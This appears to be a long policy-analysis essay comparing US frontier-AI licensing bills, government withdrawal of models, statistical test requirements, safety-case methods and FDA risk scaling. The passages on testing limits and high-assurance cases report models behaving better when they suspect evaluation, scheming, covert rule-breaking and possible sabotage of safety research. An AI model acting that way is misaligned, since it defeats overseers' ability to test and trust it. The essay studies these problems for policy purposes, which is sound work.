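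One criterion was the applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". Rewarding this is sensible for the same reason that the scientists at the first International Dialogue wanted developers to submit predictions. Another criterion, the applicant's reputation, is harder to defend, because officials could use it to favour established companies or to punish one they disliked.

A company that lost could go to an appeal board, which could reconsider the matter from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this protected against the wrong mistake, since the priority should be to avoid approving a dangerous model. If each of three independent reviews had a 10% chance of wrongly approving such a model, a company willing to appeal twice would get it approved about 27% of the time. The bill partly addressed this by letting a second official in the agency challenge its head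 for being too lenient, as Jules Robins, another reader Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out.

For systems of extremely high concern, the agency would consider whether the developer had mathematical proofs of alignment and whether the system was "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction. The evidence demanded therefore rose from none to monthly tests, then a scored application, then something close to proof. Mowshowitz expected that no existing system in the top tier could meet that last standard, and he considered this the right result. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before publication.

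The model bill that the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced the following April gave independent auditors a larger role. They would have to certify that a frontier system had sufficient safeguards against catastrophe. A federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Developers who spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt. The auditor's certificate gives officials a second opinion, but the word "sufficient" leaves the acceptable level of risk as undefined as the 2024 rubrics did.

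### A veto for the Commerce Department

Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed a lighter system in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). They introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or specialised in subjects such as biology or hacking.

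An Under Secretary of Commerce would have designed a standard evaluation and a rubric for judging the results. The developer would have run the evaluation on its own model and submitted the results. The Under Secretary could then have opened a review of up to 90 days, and could have prohibited deployment after finding that the model "poses insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks to national security". Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

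This power let the government block a release but did not require developers to get approval first. If the Under Secretary never opened a review, the developer could release the model after submitting its results. The senators did not expressly require the developer to wait for a review to finish, though the department could have set timelines by regulation.

The burden of proof was less clear once a review began. The Under Secretary had to decide whether the developer "has sufficiently mitigated" the dangers, which suggests that the developer had to show it. But the Under Secretary could prohibit a model only after making a finding against it. If tests of a safeguard were inconclusive, a cautious official could treat the doubt as insufficient mitigation and block the model, while another could conclude that nobody had established a danger. Both decisions would have been consistent with the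 bill, because the senators did not define "sufficiently".

S. 5616 had no tiers above its computing threshold. Its most useful contribution was to have officials measure risk against what a person could do "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". Unlike the baseline in NIST's draft guidance, this baseline would not have risen with each release, so the tenth large model would have faced the same comparison as the first. The bill also limited the evaluation to weapons and cyberattacks, so the Under Secretary could not have required a test for loss of control as a risk in itself.

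### A duty to take part in testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to participate and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. No one could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

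The bill would let a developer release a model that had failed every test, so calling it a licensing bill, as some descriptions do, goes too far. To deploy a model, the developer would only have to "participate in the program" and provide what the department requests. The department might interpret participation to include waiting for its tests to finish, which would let it delay a release, but the bill would give it no ground for refusing one.

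The programme was meant to gather evidence for a later law. The department would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which covered loss of control, deception by AI systems and serious damage to labour markets. Its red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Within 360 days, the department would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements to Congress. Testers who do not work for the developer would have supplied the "empirical evidence" that Newsom wanted when he vetoed California's bill. But until Congress acted on the recommendations, there would be no risk limit, standard of evidence or tier at which the duties increased.

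### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a more developed proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. They had earlier released a broader draft, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called the most serious bipartisan effort yet. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's law. Unlike that law, the bill also defines how much of that risk is acceptable.

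Developers have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". To meet this test, their precautions must be "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Most of the other texts set no such risk limit, but this one allows more risk for models with greater anticipated benefits.

Suppose a model brings $40 billion of benefits a year, and the only disaster it could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of disaster is below 4%. If the model brought only $4 billion of benefits, the limit would be 0.4%, so the test allows the more useful model a ten times higher chance of disaster. Since the most capable models will usually be expected to bring the largest benefits, the test could allow more danger as capabilities grow, which is the opposite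 of what most proportionality clauses are meant to do.

The test also permits risks that a developer could cheaply reduce. Suppose the $40 billion model has a 1% yearly chance of causing the disaster, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A $10 million filter would halve that chance and prevent $5 billion of damage on average. A court applying Learned Hand's formula would probably find the developer negligent for omitting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's mitigation is acceptable without the filter because the benefits are already four times the expected damage.

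The bill also does not specify whose benefits count in the calculation, or whether to subtract what people could have achieved with an older model. An evaluator who wanted to approve a model could credit it with every disease it might help cure. The bill does not explain how to weigh deaths against money or convenience. The people who gain from a model are not always those who would suffer in a disaster, as the debate over liability in California showed.

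One advantage of the wording is that evaluators must consider probability, so they can include the chance that the developer's analysis is wrong. In the earlier example, a developer is 95% confident that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and the risk is 1 in 100 if the analysis is mistaken. If the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage, an evaluator who trusts the analysis completely would put the expected damage at $100 million a year, while one who includes the 5% doubt would put it at about $600 million. Doubt then counts against the model, and counts for more when the possible disaster is larger, as a good proportionality clause should require. But evaluators are free to leave this doubt out. The bill requires no level of confidence, and the word "ensure" cannot supply one, since nobody can be certain about benefits that a model has yet to produce.

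### Licensed evaluators and their methods

The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a licensed evaluator that assesses whether their precautions meet the test. Evaluators would examine both internal use and public release, and would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

An organisation that wants a licence to assess AI models proposes its own methods in a plan, which lists the benchmarks and metrics it would use and explains how it would keep them up to date. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the organisation assesses reach acceptable levels. The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements for assessments and can revoke a licence if the methods become obsolete.

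This arrangement lets methods change as fast as the models, which answers the objection that fixed tests soon go out of date. But two licensed evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one estimates its benefits over a year and the other over a decade, and the developer chooses which to hire. The bill addresses part of this problem by requiring evaluators to be independent of the AI industry and allowing the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. An evaluator can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the test, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

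Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed evaluator would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a familiar legal standard that is more demanding than the usual civil one, which only requires a claim to be more likely true than not. The sponsors did not specify any standard of proof for deciding that a model is safe.

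An unfavourable assessment does not by itself stop a release. The evaluator sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe its planned response, and the evaluator has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill sets fines for refusing access, missing a report or misleading officials, but no specific fine for ignoring a recommended correction. The Under Secretary's regulations could fill this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

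### Duties that follow the money

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report on internal use |
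| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years. They spare small companies the cost of an evaluator, and spending roughly indicates capability, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory that spent $20 billion building a powerful model for its own research and sold nothing would not need a safety framework, an audit or an evaluator, because it would have no revenue. A company that sold a weaker model to millions of people would need all three.

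The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending after considering advances in efficiency, among other things. But those advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The Under Secretary cannot lower a threshold, so Congress would have to pass another law to do so.

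Severity does affect one duty, because the evaluator decides how often to report based on the "nature, severity, and evolution" of the risks, with a minimum of once every six months. A company whose model can help design pathogens might therefore receive a report every month. The company must also receive a new report within seven days if the evaluator decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The scaling applies to how often the evaluator reports, so a monthly report would be more up to date than a half-yearly one but may be no more convincing.

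The capacity to run this system is also in doubt, and an official's finding that a method is "adequate" means little without people who can judge the method. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill mentions the Under Secretary's post but has no section setting up the office, no budget, no hiring powers and little authority to charge fees. The Under Secretary would still have to write most of the regulations within 180 days. S. 5616 had authorised $50 million and special hiring rules for a similar office. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a related weakness in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, whose evaluations and audits depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state.

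### What the Commerce Secretary must show

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is separate from the evaluators' test and covers small developers as well as large ones, including laboratories with no revenue.

The definition of "imminent" is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. It means a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. A model that gives terrorists a small but material chance of making a weapon would then meet the definition as soon as it was available. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, since the word would otherwise have little effect. The Secretary also does not have to consider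 the model's benefits, so the government could suspend a model that an evaluator had properly found acceptable.

A suspension normally begins with a provisional order. To issue one, the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination", and can skip advance notice to the developer if the danger is too pressing. The developer has 10 days after being served to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lapses no later than 45 days after it is served unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

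At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence supports the order". Neither the bill nor the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Courts have compared that standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. If the phrase means the same in the bill, the Secretary could suspend a model without showing that the danger is more likely than not to be real.

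That would be a reasonable standard for a short emergency. A 10% chance that a model can help someone start a pandemic is a good reason to suspend it for six weeks, even though the model is probably harmless. The standard is less suitable for a suspension that the Secretary can renew indefinitely. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time, but the bill does not raise the standard, so that finding could rest on evidence no stronger than before.

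Under the bill, the Secretary or a hearing officer whom the Secretary appoints conducts the hearing, and the Secretary makes the final decision. The burden of proof offers limited protection because the Secretary both bears it and decides whether it has been met.

For a final order, the Secretary must publish a written finding with its factual basis, except for any sensitive parts. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. This discourages the Secretary from publishing methods, because doing so makes the assessment mandatory and gives the developer something to challenge. The simplest remedy would be to require the Secretary to publish the methods before issuing a final order.

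The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. The judge may overturn it only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Suppose the Secretary's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and the developer's experts put it at 0.1%. If the Secretary considered both estimates and gave a sensible reason for preferring the higher one, the judge should uphold the order, even if the judge finds the lower one more convincing. If a provisional order lapses without a final order, the developer can challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds.

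The FRONTIER Act pairs its blocking power with some good protections for developers. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order once those conditions are met, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the Act would therefore make the government state what would allow work to resume as soon as it stopped a model.

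The House had not passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate Commerce Committee had also planned to consider frontier AI legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*.

### Anthropic's draft and the courts

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Like that act, Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

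To stop a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The Next Web reported that the department would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

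| | S. 5616 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Under Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge |
| Ground | "Insufficiently mitigated" weapons or cyber risks | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| If the experts disagree | The Under Secretary decides, subject to the Secretary | The Secretary's reasonable view stands | The government must persuade the judge |

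Inconclusive evidence favours the government under the FRONTIER Act and the developer under Anthropic's draft. In the example with estimates of 20% and 0.1%, the government would probably keep its order under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft it would have to convince a judge with no special knowledge of AI that its experts were right. The model would normally stay available while the judge considered the petition, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it.

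Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell judges to consider the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model available. The draft's list for judges did include the drawbacks of blocking a model, though a sensible judge would probably weigh both. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order harder to obtain than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

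Hashim acknowledges that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. There is also a fair argument for independent judges, because the FRONTIER Act gives a political appointee wide discretion over a handful of companies, and an administration could use that discretion against a company that had displeased it. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But the draft could have protected companies from abuse while keeping deference to independent evaluators, who do not work for the administration. For instance, a judge could presume that a licensed evaluator's finding of danger was correct unless the developer disproved it.

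The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own policy, which concludes that third parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Under the draft, nobody checks the third parties' qualifications, and their conclusions carry no special weight in court.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei called for in his November essay could gather much better evidence than a self-certified auditor who visits once a year. Whether that evidence could stop a model would still depend on how much weight a judge or official was required to give it.

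### The models withdrawn in June 2026

Before Anthropic's draft leaked, the government had shown that it could remove a frontier model without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, according to LawAI. Officials were worried about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's most powerful models. An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, so in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone.

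Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that the action forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework", under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But even under a voluntary framework, a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw two models has a strong reason to get the government's agreement before release. LawAI reports that commentators with very different politics described the result as de facto licensing, and treats this as an argument for legislation.

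This is a licensing system, but the administration has not published a risk limit for frontier models, a required level of confidence or a list of the evidence that would satisfy officials. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why the models were too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable on 1 July. Anthropic may have added safeguards, officials may have changed their estimate of the danger, or the two sides may have reached a political compromise. Other developers need to know which happened, because only the first two would help them work out what evidence to prepare.

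Some secrecy is reasonable when the evidence concerns ways to attack computer systems, but officials could still publish the standard that the evidence must meet. They could require, for example, that a model not enable an unskilled person to break into a well-defended network, and that an outside team first spend a month trying to make it do so. Developers could then prepare their evidence in advance, and Congress could judge whether the standard was too weak or too strict.

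Developers can expect little help from the courts, because the main export control statute exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary judicial review of government action. The FRONTIER Act's review, though deferential, would give a developer more protection. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration that wanted to repeat the June withdrawal on that ground would need a written finding for any withdrawal longer than 45 days. It might avoid this requirement by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreign rivals. An export control that names only foreign nationals would fit that reason well.

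## Whether the amount of evidence can be calculated

Statisticians can calculate how many tests a claim of safety needs, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer wants to show that a safeguard fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The developer can exclude a failure rate above p with confidence C once that chance is no more than 1 − C, which requires:

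n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to exclude | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 tests | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 691,000 |

These figures assume that no test fails. To allow for one failure and still show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to plan about 47,000 tests.

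Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many tests, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. A proportionality clause that does not specify which to tighten therefore does not determine the cost of testing. If officials think a new model is ten times as dangerous as the last one, they could cut the permitted failure rate to a tenth, which raises the number of tests from 30,000 to 300,000. Or they could cut the permitted doubt to a tenth, from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the number of tests to only 53,000. At $10 a test, the first choice costs the developer $3 million and the second $530,000.

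This calculation limits the risk per request, but most people care about the risk over a year. If attackers make 1,000 dangerous requests a year and the safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one gets through is nearly 10%. The developer would need a failure rate of 1 in 10 million to bring that yearly chance down to 1 in 10,000, and about 30 million tests without a failure to show that the safeguard meets that rate.

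In the statistical sense used here, "95% confidence" means that if the safeguard failed on at least 1 in 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 tests would be at most 5%. The probability that the safeguard meets the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely this seemed before testing.

### Why the formula fails for frontier models

The public will send requests that testers did not think of. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the data that would justify confidence may not exist, or may not apply to conditions after a model's release. The tests also tend to resemble one another. A developer might reach 30,000 tests by writing 300 requests and rewording each one 100 times. If all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 300 tests, which can exclude only failure rates above about 1%.

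Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, searching for wordings that defeat the safeguard. Such a wording might turn up only once in ten million ordinary requests, so the developer would probably never see it. But once an attacker finds one, anyone who copies it will get through nearly every time until the developer fixes the flaw. The average failure rate in the tests is of little use for estimating how long that search would take.

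The model may also behave differently when it notices a test. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which a training method reduced signs of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The underlying study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that the models often reasoned about whether they were being evaluated. They took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they thought they were being evaluated than when they did not. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. A developer who used the lower rate in the formula might be measuring how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

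More tests of the same kind cannot remove these doubts. If there is a 10% chance that the tests are misleading, that possibility adds as much to the overall risk after 30 million clean tests as after 30,000. The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice is meant to allow for such doubts.

### Putting numbers on a whole argument

Tests cannot settle the question alone, so somebody has to judge the argument that connects them to the claim of safety. Barrett and colleagues tried to make that judgement more systematic by applying Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a small part of the UK institute's cyber template.

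The chosen part concerns new kinds of cyberattack. In the expanded version, the developer claims it would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each step needs two probabilities, one for the claim given the evidence and one for a supporting assumption, for example that a shutdown rehearsal resembled a real emergency. A seventh probability covers the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay.

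Barrett and colleagues filled in invented values to show how the method works:

| Step | Claim, given the evidence | Supporting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

They gave the assumption about delays a probability of 0.8. Multiplying all seven numbers gives a confidence of 0.17 in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead (0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on). They total 1.5, which is more than 1, so this method supports no confidence in the claim.

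To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven items, by either method. A full safety case is much longer. If it had 70 such items, the developer would need about 99.93% confidence in each, including several forecasts of how executives will behave in a crisis.

Part of this severity comes from the arithmetic. Multiplication treats the items as independent, although the same team and budget may determine whether all three steps succeed. Both methods also lower the total whenever the developer adds a claim that is at all uncertain, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. If a law required 95% under such a method, a company could raise its score by merging claims or leaving out awkward ones. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by adjusting the numbers by hand, but then the result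 depends on the assessor again.

Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts to estimate the probabilities, so they experimented with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, received a summary of the group's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the copies' probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

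The panel then estimated how likely objections to the cyber template were to hold up. It gave 71% to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% to developers having incentives not to shut a model down, and 19% to models scheming and getting round fine-tuning. Ten repetitions produced similar figures, so the procedure is reproducible, which matters to an outside reviewer. But 50 copies of one model share its blind spots and can all give the same wrong answer.

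### How the method handles doubts

How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts is more useful than the final number. It requires people to look for "defeaters", specific reasons to think part of the argument is wrong. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept a minor doubt after assessing the risk it leaves.

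Barrett and colleagues considered two defeaters. The first is that some past attacks of new kinds went undetected for weeks, which undermines the claim of detection within a day. The second is that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the product running. They ranked the two by how likely each was to be right, how much confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, and how much work the investigation would take. The doubt about detection ranked first, and on the invented figures, refuting it would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25.

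Developers have a motive to miss defeaters in their own work, so the study recommends challengers both inside and outside the company. It cites a missile defence system whose external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. One person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Some doubts are hard to handle this way. If doubt about the monitoring remains, the method requires the developer to assess the resulting risk, which means estimating the harm from new kinds of attack that nobody can foresee.

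Barrett and colleagues concluded that the overall percentages can help to compare two versions of an argument or find its weakest part, but that nobody should trust them as absolute measures of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby hold the same view of their own method. Practitioners are warier still. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 19 of them, in which only one had a positive opinion of putting numbers on confidence and 13 had negative opinions.

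Barrett and colleagues accept that the required confidence should rise with the danger, but Assurance 2.0 does not specify by how much. They warn that even 95% confidence could be far too low for high-risk systems. They think the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them. That would be valuable, but it gives a regulator little to enforce when the two sides disagree.

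They also suggest rewriting the top claim to say that the chance of damage above a stated sum is at most a stated percentage, rather than that a model poses no "unacceptable" risk. A developer could be more confident of this weaker claim, and a reviewer could see the risk limit and the confidence separately.

### What established safety engineering would add

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for mostly justifying a finished model. They start earlier, with how developers produce the evidence. In established industries, engineers identify the hazards, decide with those affected how much risk is acceptable, and log how they handle each hazard throughout the system's life. For a model that might help with biological weapons, the developer would record how it dealt with dangerous material in the training data, what later training achieved, what safeguards it added and what risk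 remained. A named person would then accept that risk or order more work.

A record of this kind can add more confidence than further testing because it is a different kind of evidence. Suppose a model passes a set of tests, leaving a reviewer 80% sure that it is safe. A safe model would pass a second, similar set 90% of the time, and an unsafe model that had passed the first set would pass the second 80% of the time. A pass then raises the reviewer's confidence only to 82%. If the second check instead looks for a different kind of problem, and an unsafe model would pass it only 20% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 95%. Under a clause that requires only more evidence, these two checks count equally.

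Other industries also have scales that come closer to a proportionality rule. Engineers use a risk assessment to set a "safety integrity level", which determines how much the safety measures must reduce the risk. Although engineers have long had reservations about these levels, Feakins and colleagues think similar standards could help with AI. But they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier models.

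Risk assessment usually combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then produce an infinite risk, so the calculation could not distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. They suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, which the Ministry of Defence also uses. Under this principle, a developer may forgo a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce, and no cost would be grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk. The principle therefore works only if somebody first puts a finite value on the catastrophe or sets a maximum probability.

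*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also finds that emerging practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management. It separates this problem from a lack of scientific consensus and from poor implementation. Because these problems are separate, Feakins and colleagues' remedy would not solve all of them. Developers could adopt hazard logs and named risk owners now, but they cannot use a hazard log to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities.

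### Whether companies could produce a high-assurance case

A high-assurance safety case would show that a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. There is a strong argument that companies will not produce such a case for AI that outperforms the best human experts, at least if that AI arrives within a few years.

The case would have to cover theft of the model by the most capable states, and security good enough to stop them would greatly slow the company's own work. It would also have to address the possibility that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals. The conclusion on that question depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. Suppose one expert starts with a 50% estimate that the model is scheming and another starts with 5%. If both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the model is harmless, the first expert's estimate falls to about 9% and the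 second's to about 0.5%.

If the limit on catastrophic risk is 0.2%, and a scheming model would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, neither expert's estimate is low enough. The developer would have to show that its safeguards would stop the model about 98% of the time to satisfy the first expert, and about 62% to satisfy the second. The higher figure would be hard to demonstrate against a model that is better than its testers at most intellectual work. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, but the developer would first need good evidence that those systems had not sabotaged it.

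The argument also holds that filling these gaps might take years, and that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay releases, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but no rule tied that delay to a safety case. If companies would go ahead after failing to make the case, researchers might do more good by looking for clear evidence of danger that could persuade governments, or by finding out which safeguards work best.

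Feakins and colleagues reply to a critic who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They say that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the criticism applies to "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to confirm what it has already decided. This is a good defence of safety cases as a way of working, because a company that cannot reach high assurance may still discover a serious hazard while trying. But the reply does not show that high assurance is achievable.

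A stronger reply is that the argument is about what companies will do voluntarily, and lawmakers can change their incentives. If every developer in a market needs an adequate safety case, a company no longer falls behind domestic rivals by waiting for the evidence. Even a failed safety case is useful, because a regulator has good reason to refuse permission if a company can't justify an estimate of catastrophic risk below 5%. This works only if the regulator has the power to refuse and governments find some way to restrain developers abroad. Anyone who makes this reply must also accept that the requirement might stop the most advanced development for years.

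### How the US drug regulator scales its demand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, has drafted a more workable rule for a narrower problem. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs.

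The company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then rates the "model risk" on two scales. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the AI compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong answer would be, and the FDA recommends considering both its severity and probability. The work to establish the model's credibility should be "commensurate with the AI model risk".

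The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In a trial of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, an AI model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In a factory, an AI system checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A mistake could cause medication errors, so the consequence is also high. But staff measure a sample from each batch as well, so the AI's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

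In its draft, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria for a high-risk model and may ask for far more detail about the data, training and testing. It says companies should report every performance estimate with a confidence interval. The draft gives no general pass mark and no formula for how much more evidence a high-risk model needs than a medium-risk one. Instead, the FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and testing plan with it before carrying out the plan, which leaves them less room to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results.

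If either the company or the FDA finds the evidence insufficient, the company can test more rigorously, add data, introduce controls or change its modelling approach. It can also bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the AI, or it may have to give up using the model for that purpose. Reducing reliance on the AI can take less work than proving that it is reliable, and few of the texts on frontier models offer developers that choice so plainly.

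The guidance is not binding, and in July 2026 Drug Discovery News still listed it as a draft pending finalisation. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported the same month that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. The FDA has more experience than any regulator of frontier models. Its drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

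Frontier developers could borrow the idea of influence by asking how much of their safety claim depends on a single test or filter. The rest of the scheme would be harder to copy. A drug company's model has one defined job, so the agency can compare its outputs with measurements from patients or vials. A general-purpose model does many different tasks, and for the worst harms its developer cannot check its predictions against a sample of measured outcomes.
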